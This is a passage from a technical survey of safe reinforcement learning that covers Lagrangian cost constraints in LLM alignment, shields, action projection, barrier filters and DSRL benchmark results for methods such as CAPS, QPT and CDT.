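Dai and colleagues first require C ≤ 0 for every response, then replace this constraint with a limit on the average cost, because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that all possible responses are safe. Training alternates between updating the language model to maximise R − λC and updating λ. The average limit is much weaker than the original constraint. Unlike the costs in earlier sections, C can be negative, so safe responses can offset harmful ones. Nine refusals with a cost of −1 and one harmful answer with a cost of 8 have an average cost of −0.1. This meets a limit of zero, but a filter that applied the same limit to each response would reject the harmful answer.

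Dai and colleagues put Alpaca-7B, a seven-billion-parameter language model, through three rounds of annotation and training. From the second round on, researchers also searched for prompts that still produced harmful answers and added them to the training set. Human evaluators judged the final model both more helpful and less harmful than the original. The method also balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than a fixed weighting did. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) criticizes the amount of training required, since the designer has to train a reward model, a cost model and the language model itself.

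Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, leave the language model unchanged. Their method, LARA, samples N complete responses to a prompt and returns the one with the highest R − λC. To find λ, it first draws responses to a small set of calibration prompts. It then considers the distribution

$$\pi_\lambda(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{R(x,y)-\lambda\,C(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),$$

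in which π_ref is the original model, x the prompt, y the response and β a constant that keeps the result close to the original. The average cost under this distribution never rises as λ rises, so a binary search finds the λ at which it equals the limit. A new limit requires only a new search. In their tests, choosing among N samples gave the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness of the methods that leave the model unchanged, and it came close to methods that retrain it.

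Chittepu and colleagues describe the limit as a soft constraint on the average cost, and they say that it applies exactly when LARA picks among complete responses. But returning the best of N samples is not the same as drawing from π_λ. Suppose a model gives three responses equally often, with the costs and rewards of "wait", "slow" and "fast". With β = 1 and a limit of 5, the search gives a λ just below 1. Three ways of choosing a response then have these averages:

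| Way of choosing | Average cost | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw from π_λ | 5.0 | 6.9 |
| Highest R − λC among four samples | 8.1 | 10.0 |
| Cost filter on four samples, lowest cost if none passes | 3.3 | 3.7 |

The second method returns "fast" whenever it is among the samples, because "fast" scores slightly higher than "wait". If λ were just above 1, the method would prefer "wait" and the average cost would drop to 1.9. Real responses have many different scores, so the average cost would fall more gradually as λ increased, but a designer should still set λ by measuring the cost of the responses she will actually return.

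LARA's choices also depend on the calibration prompts. If few of these prompts invite harmful answers, the average cost may meet the limit with λ = 0. LARA then chooses by helpfulness alone, even when a user asks something dangerous. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that a mismatch between calibration and real prompts can affect the result. A cost filter tests each response separately, so it doesn't depend on the mix of prompts.

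*On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) aims to meet the stricter requirement that a response stay within its safety budget with probability 1. It treats writing a response as a constrained Markov decision process in which each action adds to the text and may add to the safety cost.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty. An ordinary fixed penalty has the weaknesses described at the start, but a penalty can also apply only to the part of the cost above the limit b:

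$$R-w\,\max\{0,\ C-b\}.$$

In the running example, "slow" is the best choice for any w above 1.6, because "fast" then scores less than 4 and the other two actions keep their full reward. When w is large enough, the highest-scoring action is within the limit if any candidate is, and otherwise it is the one with the lowest cost. This score therefore leads to the same choice as cost-filtered selection, including the fallback.

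## Comparison with shields and action projection

Cost filters and Lagrangian methods both learn what is dangerous from costs that some agent has already incurred. A shield uses a model of the system to identify dangerous actions before the agent takes them, so it can prevent even the first accident, but somebody has to supply the model. Action projection, a related technique for continuous controls, replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one.

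### How a shield finds the safe actions

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues brought shields to reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018). Their shield needs a specification in temporal logic, a formal language for describing how a system behaves over time. It also needs an abstract model, which lists the states that may follow each action and omits details irrelevant to safety.

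A simplified version of their water-tank example shows how the two fit together. The water level must stay strictly between 0 and 100 litres at every step, which temporal logic writes as

$$\mathbf{G}\,(0<\text{level}<100).$$

With the valve open, the level rises by 0 to 2 litres per step, depending on how much water people use. With the valve closed, it falls by 0 to 1 litre. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each new position for at least three steps. Opening it at 95 litres is therefore harmless for two steps, but the level may reach 101 in the third, before the agent can close the valve.

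The shield finds such traps by elimination, as MoViL does. MoViL uses neural networks, but the shield computes the set of safe states exactly from the model and continues until it can remove no more states. An action is safe if all the states that may follow it are in the final set. In the tank example, the agent may open the valve at 93 litres or less and close it at 4 litres or more.

If the agent starts in the final set, at least one action is always safe, so the shield never needs a fallback. The agent also never breaks the specification, even during training, as long as the model includes every possible outcome. The model does not need to include the probability of each outcome.

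Alshiekh and colleagues place the shield either before or after the agent's choice:

- **Before the choice**, the shield gives the agent a list of safe actions. If the agent takes the one with the highest reward estimate, this is cost-filtered selection with a different safety test.
- **After the choice**, the shield checks the agent's proposal and replaces it only if it is unsafe. This is propose-then-correct, as in Recovery RL.

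The agent can also submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield takes the first safe one. Suppose the specification forbids any action in the running example that costs more than 5. If the agent proposes only "fast", the shield may replace it with "slow" or "wait". If the agent ranks all three actions by estimated reward, the shield rejects "fast" and takes "slow", so both positions lead to the same choice.

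A shield can enforce a cost limit on every episode if its model tracks the remaining budget. It cannot enforce a limit on the average cost, because its specification applies to each episode separately. A shielded agent, like a filtered one, therefore cannot use the coin toss between "wait" and "fast".

### Shields that compare risks

In many systems every action carries some risk, and a strict shield would then leave no states in its safe set. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues address this in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields* (2020), which they test on the arcade game Pac-Man and on robots in a warehouse. Their model includes probabilities. For each action, the shield computes p(s,a), the probability of a violation within a fixed number of steps if the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. It then allows the actions that satisfy

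$$\delta\,p(s,a)\le\min_{a'}p(s,a').$$

The designer chooses δ between 0 and 1. At δ = 1 only the safest actions pass, while at δ = 0.5 an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one. A fixed limit on the probability gives different results:

| Situation | Risk of safest action | Risk of alternative | Relative rule, δ = 0.5 | Fixed limit of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 0.001 | 0.004 | Removes the alternative | Keeps both |
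| Crowded aisle | 0.2 | 0.3 | Keeps both | Removes both |

The relative rule always leaves at least one action, and it lets an agent that is already in danger keep pursuing its task. However, it is stricter on the open floor than in the crowded aisle, where a mistake is far more likely. It also puts no limit on the total risk in an episode. As with a least-cost critic and a fixed limit, an agent that keeps taking the riskiest permitted action can fail with a probability much higher than p(s,a).

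### What each guarantee depends on

A shield's guarantee depends on its model and specification, while a learned filter's depends on its cost critic. The tank example can show how each fails.

Suppose the tank loses an extra litre per step through a leak the engineer doesn't know about. The shield still allows the agent to close the valve at 4 litres, because the model predicts a loss of at most 3 litres over the next three steps. The true loss can be 6 litres, so the tank may run dry. More training doesn't help, because the shield doesn't learn from data. A cost critic trained on data from the leaking tank can raise its cost estimate for closing the valve, even if no one finds the leak.

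Now suppose there is no leak, but the valve needs ten steps to reopen. Closing it at 4 litres empties the tank only if demand is unusually high, which happens once in 10,000 closures. If running dry costs 100,000, closing the valve has an expected cost of 10, twice a limit of 5. But a dataset with 5,000 such closures has a 61 per cent chance of containing no dry tank, in which case a critic trained on it could estimate the cost as zero. A shield whose model includes the delay and the high demand would forbid the action, however rarely the tank would run dry.

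An engineer can make a shield more cautious by adding possible outcomes to its model. For example, if she allows for a leak of up to 1 litre per step, the shield closes the valve only at higher levels. Each allowance also rules out actions that are safe in the real tank, much as a margin on a cost estimate does.

Computing a shield also takes much more work as the model grows. Ten variables with ten possible values each give ten billion states. This is one reason to leave everything irrelevant to safety out of the model, but the engineer has to know what is irrelevant. A cost critic can take a camera image as input without anyone specifying how the scene will change.

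### Projection and the safety layer

If the set of safe actions has a simple enough shape, an agent with continuous controls can calculate the safe action closest to its proposal instead of sampling candidates.

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, use this idea to keep a measured quantity, such as a temperature, within a limit at every step. Their safety layer predicts this quantity one step ahead, whereas a cost critic predicts the total cost to come. If y is the present value and a is the action, the predicted next value is

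$$y+g(s)^{\top}a.$$

A small neural network computes the vector g(s), which gives the effect of each control in the current state. The prediction is linear in the action, though g can depend on the state in a complicated way.

Let a₀ be the agent's proposal and ℓ the limit. The safety layer solves

$$\min_{a}\ \tfrac12\|a-a_0\|^2\quad\text{such that}\quad y+g^{\top}a\le\ell .$$

If the proposal meets the limit, it stays as it is. Otherwise the solution lies exactly on the limit. Setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero gives a − a₀ + λg = 0, so the correction is always in the direction of −g:

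$$a^{*}=a_0-\lambda g .$$

Putting this into y + gᵀa* = ℓ and solving for λ gives

$$\lambda=\frac{\max\{0,\ y+g^{\top}a_0-\ell\}}{g^{\top}g}.$$

The numerator is the predicted excess over the limit. The multiplier λ applies only to this decision, whereas a Lagrangian method adjusts its multiplier throughout training.

For example, suppose a machine has two motors, its temperature is 2 degrees above normal, and the limit is 5. One unit of power raises the temperature by 2 degrees in the first motor and by 1 degree in the second, so g = (2, 1). The agent proposes a₀ = (2, 2). The predicted temperature is 2 + 4 + 2 = 8, which is 3 degrees too high. Since gᵀg = 5, λ is 3/5 = 0.6, and the corrected action is

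$$a^{*}=(2,2)-0.6\times(2,1)=(0.8,\,1.4).$$

The new prediction is 2 + 1.6 + 1.4 = 5, exactly the limit.

This formula works for several limits if at most one requires a correction at a time. Dalal and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable for an agent avoiding obstacles, because one obstacle is usually closest. If two limits conflict, the agent can try the possible combinations of active limits or use a general optimisation program, which takes longer.

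They tested the safety layer on four simulated tasks in which a ball or a spaceship had to reach a target without touching the boundaries. The network for g learned from 1,000 episodes of random actions before the agent's training began. With the safety layer, the agent never broke a constraint in any of ten training runs per task. Agents that were instead penalized near the boundaries still broke constraints many times, even with the best of six penalty margins. In both spaceship tasks, only the agent with the safety layer learned a good policy, because the others kept hitting walls, which ended their episodes.

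The corrected action lies exactly on the predicted limit, so even a slight underestimate can cause a violation. Dalal and colleagues therefore placed the limits slightly inside the real boundaries, which also gave objects with momentum time to turn. The method suits systems that need only one or a few corrections. A heavy vehicle that takes 20 steps to stop would need a much larger margin or a prediction further ahead.

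A more accurate prediction model also did not always make the agent safer. When Dalal and colleagues collected data by repeating one random action throughout each episode, the network for g had smaller errors on the test data, but the safety layer worked less well. They attribute this to less varied exploration. A network's average error can be low even when its errors are large for the actions that the layer has to correct.

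### Why the nearest safe action may not be the best

Projection minimises the change to the action and ignores how much reward the change costs. In the machine example, suppose the first motor matters more to the task and the reward estimate is

$$Q_r=10-4(a_1-2)^2-(a_2-2)^2 .$$

The proposal (2, 2) has the highest reward, but it is too hot. Reducing the second motor's power more than the first's gives a better safe action than projection does:

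| Action | Predicted temperature | Distance from proposal | Reward estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal, (2, 2) | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Nearest safe action, (0.8, 1.4) | 5 | 1.34 | 3.88 |
| Most rewarding safe action, (1.25, 0.5) | 5 | 1.68 | 5.50 |

Cost-filtered selection would choose (1.25, 0.5) if it were among the candidates. Projection also depends on the units of the controls, because expressing the second motor's power in smaller units gives changes to it more weight in the distance. The designer can weight the controls differently, but the best weights depend on the reward in each state.

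Projection needs only one proposed action and always finds a safe action if the model allows one, whereas a sampled set of candidates can miss a narrow safe region. As with other propose-then-correct methods, errors in the reward critic do not affect the correction.

### Training a policy with projection

An agent that trains with projection can learn to propose actions that lead to better corrections. If it proposes (3.25, 1.5) in the machine example, the predicted temperature is 10 and λ is 1, so the corrected action is (1.25, 0.5), which is the best safe action. What the agent learns depends partly on whether its algorithm treats projection as part of the environment or as part of the policy. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches.

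If projection is part of the environment, the agent doesn't observe the correction. Its critic learns to predict what follows each proposed action, and the training algorithm needs no modification. If projection is part of the policy, the critic evaluates the corrected action, and the training algorithm calculates how that action varies with the proposed one.

In both cases, several proposals can lead to the same executed action, which Markgraf and colleagues call action aliasing. Three proposals in the machine example have this property:

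| Proposal | Executed action | Squared distance | Penalty at w = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.2, 1.6) | (0.8, 1.4) | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| (2, 2) | (0.8, 1.4) | 1.8 | 0.18 |
| (4, 3) | (0.8, 1.4) | 12.8 | 1.28 |

All three proposals lead to the same next state and reward, so an exact critic for proposals gives them the same value. The agent gets no signal to move from (4, 3) towards the safe actions. If projection is part of the policy, the same loss of information appears in the matrix of derivatives of the executed action with respect to the proposal:

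$$\frac{\partial a^{*}}{\partial a_0}=I-\frac{gg^{\top}}{g^{\top}g}.$$

Multiplying this matrix by g gives zero, so moving the proposal in the direction of g doesn't change the executed action. The agent can still improve by moving along the limit, which is how it could learn to propose (3.25, 1.5). But if the best action lies well inside the safe region, an agent that proposes actions outside that region may get stuck on the limit.

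Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same in both versions. The training updates are also identical for some algorithms, such as A2C, which samples actions from a probability distribution and learns a critic that evaluates only states. The updates differ for algorithms such as TD3, whose policy outputs a single action and whose critic evaluates state-action pairs.

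Markgraf and colleagues ran experiments on a pendulum, a quadrotor, a building's energy system and navigation around obstacles. With TD3 and no remedy for aliasing, treating projection as part of the environment worked clearly better than treating it as part of the policy in every task except the pendulum, where the results were similar. Several training runs of the policy version failed to converge. They explain that the derivatives are always zero in the direction of the correction, whereas a critic with small errors may still provide some useful signal there.

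In the environment version, the usual remedy is to subtract from the reward a penalty of w times the squared distance between the proposal and the executed action. This makes proposals closer to the safe region more attractive, as the last column of the table shows. In the policy version, the designer can add the same distance to the policy's training loss, which pulls proposals to the edge of the safe region but no further. Markgraf and colleagues propose training an additional critic to estimate the total future penalty, which can also move proposals into the interior.

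In every task with TD3, at least one improved policy version matched or beat the environment version with a penalty, but it took 3 to 12 times as long to compute because the program had to differentiate through the projection. These results use the best of four penalty weights in each case, so a designer who can't try several weights may see a smaller benefit. A penalty can reduce reward when the best safe action is close to the limit. In the navigation task, every remedy slightly lowered A2C's return.

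### Which action the reward critic should learn from

When a filter replaces an action, the agent can store the outcome with either the proposed action or the executed one. Suppose the agent proposes "fast" in the running example, the filter replaces it with "slow", and the agent earns 4. If the agent stores the reward with "slow", the critic learns the correct value for "slow" and nothing about "fast". If it stores the reward with "fast", as Recovery RL would, the critic learns that proposing "fast" is worth 4, which is true only while the filter keeps replacing it with "slow".

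For cost-filtered selection, it is better to store outcomes with the executed action than with the proposed one. The agent uses the reward critic only to compare actions that pass the filter, and it executes only those actions. If outcomes were stored with proposals and an operator later raised the cost limit to 10, "Fast" would pass the filter, but its reward estimate would still be 4 instead of 12, so the agent might never try it.

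A critic trained on proposed actions can still be accurate for a policy whose actions always go through the same filter. The critic should evaluate the same kind of action it was trained on. A critic trained on executed actions has no data on "fast", so its estimate for an unfiltered "fast" is a guess.

*Constraint-Aware Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Action Scaling* (Dawood, Siddiquie et al., 2025) applies this principle to the reward critic. A network called a regulator multiplies each component of the action by a factor between 0 and 1, instead of projecting the action. The reward critic, the cost critics and the policy all learn from the scaled action, and the targets also use scaled actions for the next state. The regulator learns to lower the estimated cost without shrinking the action more than necessary. Scaling works only if weaker actions are safer, as with motor torques, and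 would be dangerous for a car that has to brake hard.

The regulator's input is less consistent because it includes the higher of two cost estimates for the unscaled action, although the cost critics learn only from scaled ones. A cost filter that learns from its own experience has a similar problem. It has to estimate the cost of actions that it will reject, but the better it works, the fewer new examples of such actions it gets. Older records of unsafe actions therefore remain useful for training the cost critic after the policy has stopped taking those actions.

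### Barrier filters with a learned model

Several recent methods combine projection with a safety test learned from data. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, learn the model and keep a fixed rule for deciding what is safe. The rule is a control barrier function, h(s), which is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones, the opposite of the sign convention used for reachability earlier. An action passes if

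$$h(s')\ge(1-\eta)\,h(s),\qquad 0<\eta\le1 .$$

Suppose h is the distance to a wall and η = 0.1. A robot 2 metres from the wall may move at most 0.2 metres closer in the next step, and at 1 metre it may move at most 0.1 metres closer. The robot therefore slows down gradually instead of having to stop at the last moment. If h starts at zero or above, it never becomes negative.

To check this condition, the filter has to predict the next state. A Koopman model describes the state by a longer list of features, z, chosen so that their changes are approximately linear even when the original system is not:

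$$z'\approx Az+Bu .$$

Here u is the action, and the matrices A and B come from recorded data. If h is also linear in the features, the barrier condition becomes a linear constraint on the action. The filter can then find the nearest safe action using the same kind of calculation as the safety layer.

The model has errors, so Kushwaha and Biron add a margin ρ to the right-hand side of the condition. As in conformal prediction, they set ρ to a high percentile of the errors on separate test data, in this case the errors in the predicted h. With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.05 metres, the robot at 2 metres may come only 0.15 metres closer. At less than ρ/η = 0.5 metres, it must choose an action that is predicted to increase the distance. A less accurate model has a larger ρ, which leaves the robot less room to move.

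Safety is guaranteed only if the margin covers every error and some action satisfies the condition at every step. When no action does, the filter relaxes the condition as little as possible, and the guarantee no longer holds. The test data may also come from random actions, which lead to different states from those the trained agent visits. Even without that problem, long episodes require a lot of data. Limiting the chance of an uncovered error to 2 per cent over 1,000 steps with two barriers requires each check to fail no more than once in 100,000 times. With 2,000 test cases, the formula gives an infinite margin, so no action can satisfy the condition.

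In simulations of a cart balancing a pole, the agent had no violations and earned at least as much reward as an unconstrained one. Results were mixed for walking and running robots, where prediction errors were large and the filter often had to relax its condition. Kushwaha and Biron also attribute these results to a barrier that checks only one step ahead. Motor forces change a robot's acceleration immediately but its position only later, so a one-step check can detect a violation too late to prevent it.

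The critics learn from executed actions, and their targets also use the filtered next action. However, the policy update uses the critics' estimates for the unfiltered proposal. A penalty for violating the barrier condition pushes proposals towards the safe region, where the filter leaves them unchanged. Until proposals reach that region, the policy relies on reward estimates for actions that have never been executed.

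### Critics that predict failure several steps ahead

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) trains a critic to serve as the safety test. The critic predicts whether a four-legged robot will get through the next H steps without a failure that ends the episode, such as a fall. Each recorded state is labelled 1 if the robot got through those steps and 0 if it failed. Later failures count for less in training because their connection to the present state is less certain.

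As the policy improves, falls become rare in new data, and the critic may get worse at predicting what leads to them. Ju and colleagues therefore store safe and unsafe examples separately and draw a fixed share of every training batch from each set. This keeps known dangers in the training data, but it can't supply examples of kinds of falls that haven't happened yet.

The shield corrects an action in the direction that raises the critic's safety value fastest. One version calculates this direction by passing the action through a simulator. If the real robot differs from the simulator, the correction may point the wrong way. The other version uses a critic that takes the action as an input, so it needs no model when the robot runs, but the accuracy of the correction depends on the critic.

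Several critics learn from the same data, and the shield uses an average of the most pessimistic predictions. It also allows a larger violation of the safety condition when the critics disagree. In the notation of the safety layer, the size of the correction becomes

$$\lambda=\frac{\text{predicted excess}}{g^{\top}g+\sigma^{2}/k},$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the critics' predictions and k is the weight of the penalty on violations. With σ = 0 this is the earlier formula. In the machine example, if σ²/k is 5, λ falls from 0.6 to 0.3, and the predicted temperature after the correction is 6.5 instead of 5.

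Disagreement between the critics thus weakens the correction, whereas in a cost filter that uses an upper confidence bound, disagreement makes the agent more cautious. A weaker correction makes sense if the critics disagree about which way to move, since a large change in the wrong direction could cause a fall. The pessimistic average partly compensates by triggering corrections earlier, but the correction may still be too small when a robot is in an unfamiliar and dangerous state.

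In simulation, Ju and colleagues tested the robot with noisy actions, sudden pushes and uneven ground. It completed more episodes than either an unshielded robot or one with a learned barrier that checked only one step ahead. The advantage over the unshielded robot was largest when the actions were often noisy.

Among the horizons tested under strong pushes, 25 steps, or half a second, worked best. A horizon of 50 steps tended to reduce both success and reward. The longer prediction is harder to learn, and the critic became too cautious in conditions that differed from those in training.

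## The measured trade-off between reward and safety

CAPS, QPT and FOCAL, the three cost-filtered selection methods described earlier, all report results on the same benchmark. These results show how often an agent that filters actions using learned critics meets its cost limit, and how much reward it gives up.

### The DSRL benchmark

*Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) introduced DSRL (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning), a set of 38 simulated tasks for agents that learn from recorded data.

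| Simulator | Tasks | What the agent does | Recorded episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium, navigation | 16 | Steers a small robot to goals or buttons, pushes a box or drives in a circle, while avoiding hazards | 40,310 |
| Safety-Gymnasium, velocity | 5 | Runs or swims as fast as a speed limit allows | 11,399 |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym | 8 | Moves a ball, car, drone or four-legged robot along a corridor or circle | 14,498 |
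| MetaDrive | 9 | Drives a car on easy, medium or hard roads in three densities of traffic | 9,000 |

Liu and colleagues made the recordings by training agents online with several safe learning algorithms, including PID Lagrangian methods, under different cost limits. They then removed episodes that duplicated the reward and cost of many others. The data therefore include both cautious episodes and high-reward ones that break the limit.

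DSRL scores a policy by two numbers. If r_min and r_max are the lowest and highest returns recorded for the task, the normalised reward of a policy with average return R is

$$\frac{R-r_{\min}}{r_{\max}-r_{\min}} .$$

The original definition multiplies this fraction by 100, but the papers below report it without doing so. If recorded returns range from 10 to 60, a policy that averages 35 scores 0.5, and one that averages 5 scores −0.1. The normalised cost is the average episode cost divided by the limit, so an average cost of 15 under a limit of 20 gives 0.75.

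Liu and colleagues rank safety above reward, so a policy with a reward of 0.02 and a cost of 0.99 beats one with a reward of 0.90 and a cost of 1.01. They also recommend testing each method at several cost limits. *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) does this with three limits and three random seeds per task and averages the scores. According to the paper, averaging over limits matters most for Lagrangian methods, because their training depends on the limit.

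### CAPS against methods without a filter

Chemingui and colleagues tested two versions of CAPS, each with one reward policy and one cost policy. The first uses implicit Q-learning (IQL), which learns values only from recorded actions. The second uses soft actor-critic with an added imitation term (SAC+BC). The cost limits were 20, 40 and 80 in Safety-Gymnasium and 10, 20 and 40 elsewhere.

The comparison includes BEAR-Lag, which adds a Lagrange multiplier to an offline learning algorithm, and the constrained decision transformer (CDT). CDT is the kind of sequence model on which QPT builds, but it uses no critics. The last three columns give average normalised reward and cost:

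| Method | Tasks within the limit | Safety-Gymnasium | Bullet-Safety-Gym | MetaDrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAPS (IQL) | 34 of 38 | 0.36, 0.72 | 0.57, 0.79 | 0.36, 0.51 |
| CAPS (SAC+BC) | 30 | 0.37, 1.02 | 0.55, 0.29 | 0.31, 0.63 |
| CDT | 18 | 0.54, 1.66 | 0.67, 1.09 | 0.35, 0.69 |
| BEAR-Lag | 12 | 0.39, 2.73 | 0.49, 3.61 | 0.02, 0.78 |

The text of the paper gives 19 safe tasks for CDT, but its table of results has only 18.

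The Lagrangian baseline did even worse than its count of 12 safe tasks suggests. On ten of them its reward was 0.08 or less, so it met the limit but accomplished almost nothing. On most of the other tasks it exceeded the limit, often by a factor of two or more. Hu and colleagues attribute such swings between unsafe and overly cautious behavior to biased cost estimates, which an offline agent cannot correct by measuring its own costs. The result is therefore evidence against offline Lagrangian learning, but it provides little evidence about agents that update the multiplier from measured costs. Some of those agents produced the recordings in DSRL.

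CDT is a more informative comparison, because it earned more reward than CAPS on average but broke the limit more often. Grouping the 38 tasks by which of the two methods met the limit separates these effects:

| Which method met the limit | Tasks | CAPS (IQL): reward, cost | CDT: reward, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 16 | 0.52, 0.54 | 0.54, 0.57 |
| Only CAPS | 18 | 0.29, 0.59 | 0.48, 1.77 |
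| Only CDT | 2 | 0.45, 1.89 | 0.63, 0.81 |
| Neither | 2 | 0.52, 1.53 | 0.62, 3.56 |

On the 16 tasks where both methods were safe, CAPS had no reward advantage, and CDT earned more on 11. The benefit of CAPS came from the 18 tasks where only it met the cost limit. On those tasks, CAPS earned 0.19 less reward than CDT, a loss of about 40 per cent, while CDT's cost was three times as high. Some of that loss was probably avoidable, since CAPS's cost was only 59 per cent of the limit.

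A count of safe tasks can also include tasks on which the policy is of little use. CAPS (IQL) had a reward of 0.10 or less on six of its 34 safe tasks. Three of these were button tasks, in which a robot must press the right button without hitting obstacles. In one of them, CAPS scored 0.03 at half the permitted cost, while CDT scored 0.53 at three times the permitted cost.

### Tighter limits

Chemingui and colleagues also varied the limit without retraining. In the table below, the first limit applies to Bullet-Safety-Gym and MetaDrive, and the second to Safety-Gymnasium:

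| Limits | CAPS (IQL), safe tasks | CAPS (SAC+BC) | CDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 10 | 18 of 38 | 15 | 11 |
| 10 and 20 | 28 | 24 | 16 |
| 15 and 30 | 31 | 29 | 19 |
| 20 and 40 | 33 | 32 | 20 |
| 30 and 60 | 33 | 34 | 22 |
| 40 and 80 | 33 | 35 | 25 |

CAPS did better than CDT at every setting, but at the tightest limits it failed on more than half of the tasks. One likely reason is that the same estimation error is a larger fraction of a low limit. If the critic's errors put the cost of an episode 3 units over the limit, the normalised cost is 43/40 ≈ 1.08 under a limit of 40 and 8/5 = 1.6 under a limit of 5.

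Another reason is that the cost policy may itself exceed a tight limit. In CarGoal1, where a car drives to a series of goals, the IQL version's cost policy incurred a cost of about 15 when it acted alone, so no choice of threshold can make it a safe fallback under a limit of 10. Training the cost policy in a separate network lowered its cost to about 10. Measuring the fallback's cost before deployment gives an engineer a rough idea of the lowest limit the agent can meet.

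The comparison may be somewhat unfair to CDT at the extra limits. CDT needs a suitable reward target for each cost limit, and its developers had published targets for only some of them. Chemingui and colleagues estimated the rest by interpolation and extrapolation. They also point out that the benchmark's designers intended it for limits higher than 5 and 10.

### More policies to choose from

In the running example, an agent with only a reward policy and a cost policy missed "slow", the best action within the limit. Extra policies with intermediate priorities should therefore raise the reward. Chemingui and colleagues tested this with two, four and eight policies:

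| Policies | IQL: safe tasks | IQL: average reward | SAC+BC: safe tasks | SAC+BC: average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34 | 0.41 | 30 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 35 | 0.40 | 32 | 0.39 |
| 8 | 32 | 0.39 | 33 | 0.38 |

Going from two policies to four did not raise the average reward over all tasks in either the SAC+BC or the IQL version, but results on individual tasks varied widely. In Hopper, where a one-legged robot runs under a speed limit, the change raised the SAC+BC reward from 0.62 to 0.80 but lowered the IQL reward from 0.41 to 0.26. Chemingui and colleagues consider four policies slightly better but prefer two because they are simpler.

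The lack of benefit from the intermediate policies is consistent with the running example, where the critics were exact. With learned critics, each extra candidate is also another action that the agent might choose because of an estimation error. The intermediate policies may also propose actions close to those of the first two policies, and so add little.

### Several methods at a limit of 10

Hu and colleagues tested QPT on all 38 tasks with a limit of 10 throughout, and ran CAPS and other methods under the same limit. BC-Safe, the simplest of these, imitates only the recorded episodes that stay within the limit. BCQ-Lag is another offline method with a Lagrange multiplier, and FISOR is the reachability method described earlier. Counting and averaging the results in their table gives:

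| Method | Tasks within the limit | Average reward over all tasks |
|---|---|---|
| QPT | 38 of 38 | 0.53 |
| BC-Safe | 37 | 0.41 |
| FISOR | 33 | 0.37 |
| CAPS | 25 | 0.31 |
| CDT | 23 | 0.51 |
| BCQ-Lag | 15 | 0.42 |

CAPS exceeded the limit on 13 tasks. This fits Chemingui and colleagues' results for the IQL version, which was safe on 18 tasks with limits of 5 and 10 and on 28 with limits of 10 and 20. Ten of the 13 violations were in navigation. On the driving tasks, CAPS was too cautious, using only a tenth of its cost allowance and earning an average reward of 0.20. A uniform safety margin would help in navigation but would make the driving agent even more cautious.

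BC-Safe, which uses plain imitation with no critics or filter, was safe on 12 more tasks than CAPS and earned more reward, which counts against cost-filtered selection. However, BC-Safe must be retrained for each cost limit, whereas CAPS can change its limit at any time. DSRL also suits imitation unusually well, because trained safe agents produced the recordings. If the cautious episodes in a dataset all earned little reward, BC-Safe would have nothing better to copy. A designer could test this with a tool from Liu and colleagues that deletes recordings in a chosen range of reward and cost.

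The Lagrangian method, BCQ-Lag, sometimes did better than CAPS. On two of the medium-difficulty driving tasks, it earned rewards of 0.92 and 0.94 at less than half the permitted cost, while CAPS earned 0.22 and 0.33.

QPT's advantage over CDT, which uses the same kind of transformer, depends on the type of task. On the 14 tasks outside MetaDrive where CDT met the cost limit, both methods averaged a reward of 0.70. On the nine MetaDrive driving tasks, where both stayed within the limit, QPT averaged 0.71 and CDT 0.42. In navigation, the methods differed mainly in safety, with CDT exceeding the limit on 14 of 16 tasks. When Hu and colleagues changed the cost target without retraining, QPT earned more reward than CDT where both stayed within the limit, but CDT earned more in two button tasks by exceeding the limit.

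QPT was safe on 38 tasks, but some of its policies on those tasks were poor. In the harder button task for the car, its reward was −0.33, well below that of the worst recorded episode, and its cost was still 99 per cent of the limit. BC-Safe got a reward of −0.01 on the same task at a lower cost.

### How much the selection step contributes

QPT uses its two critics twice. During training they push the transformer towards actions with high reward and low cost estimates, and during execution they select one of 50 candidates. Hu and colleagues switched these uses on and off in two tasks, the hardest roads with dense traffic and Hopper. The table gives reward and cost for the versions whose training data include relabelled episodes:

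| Critics used in training | Selection at execution | Driving | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.40, 0.94 | 0.54, 0.65 |
| No | Yes | 0.46, 0.91 | 0.56, 0.60 |
| Yes | No | 0.49, 0.84 | 0.69, 0.51 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.50, 0.81 | 0.88, 0.45 |

Selection alone added 0.06 in driving and 0.02 in Hopper. Training alone added more, 0.09 in driving and 0.15 in Hopper. After the transformer was trained with the critics, selection added almost nothing in driving but 0.19 in Hopper, perhaps because the trained transformer generated better candidates there.

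The relabelled episodes had an even larger effect in Hopper. Without them, and without either use of the critics, the reward was 0.04 and the cost 1.49. Adding the episodes raised the reward to 0.54 and brought the cost within the limit.

All four versions in the table met the limit, so this experiment shows how selection affects reward but not whether it can make an unsafe policy safe. Hu and colleagues also picked two tasks on which QPT improved substantially over other methods, so the gains may be smaller on other tasks.

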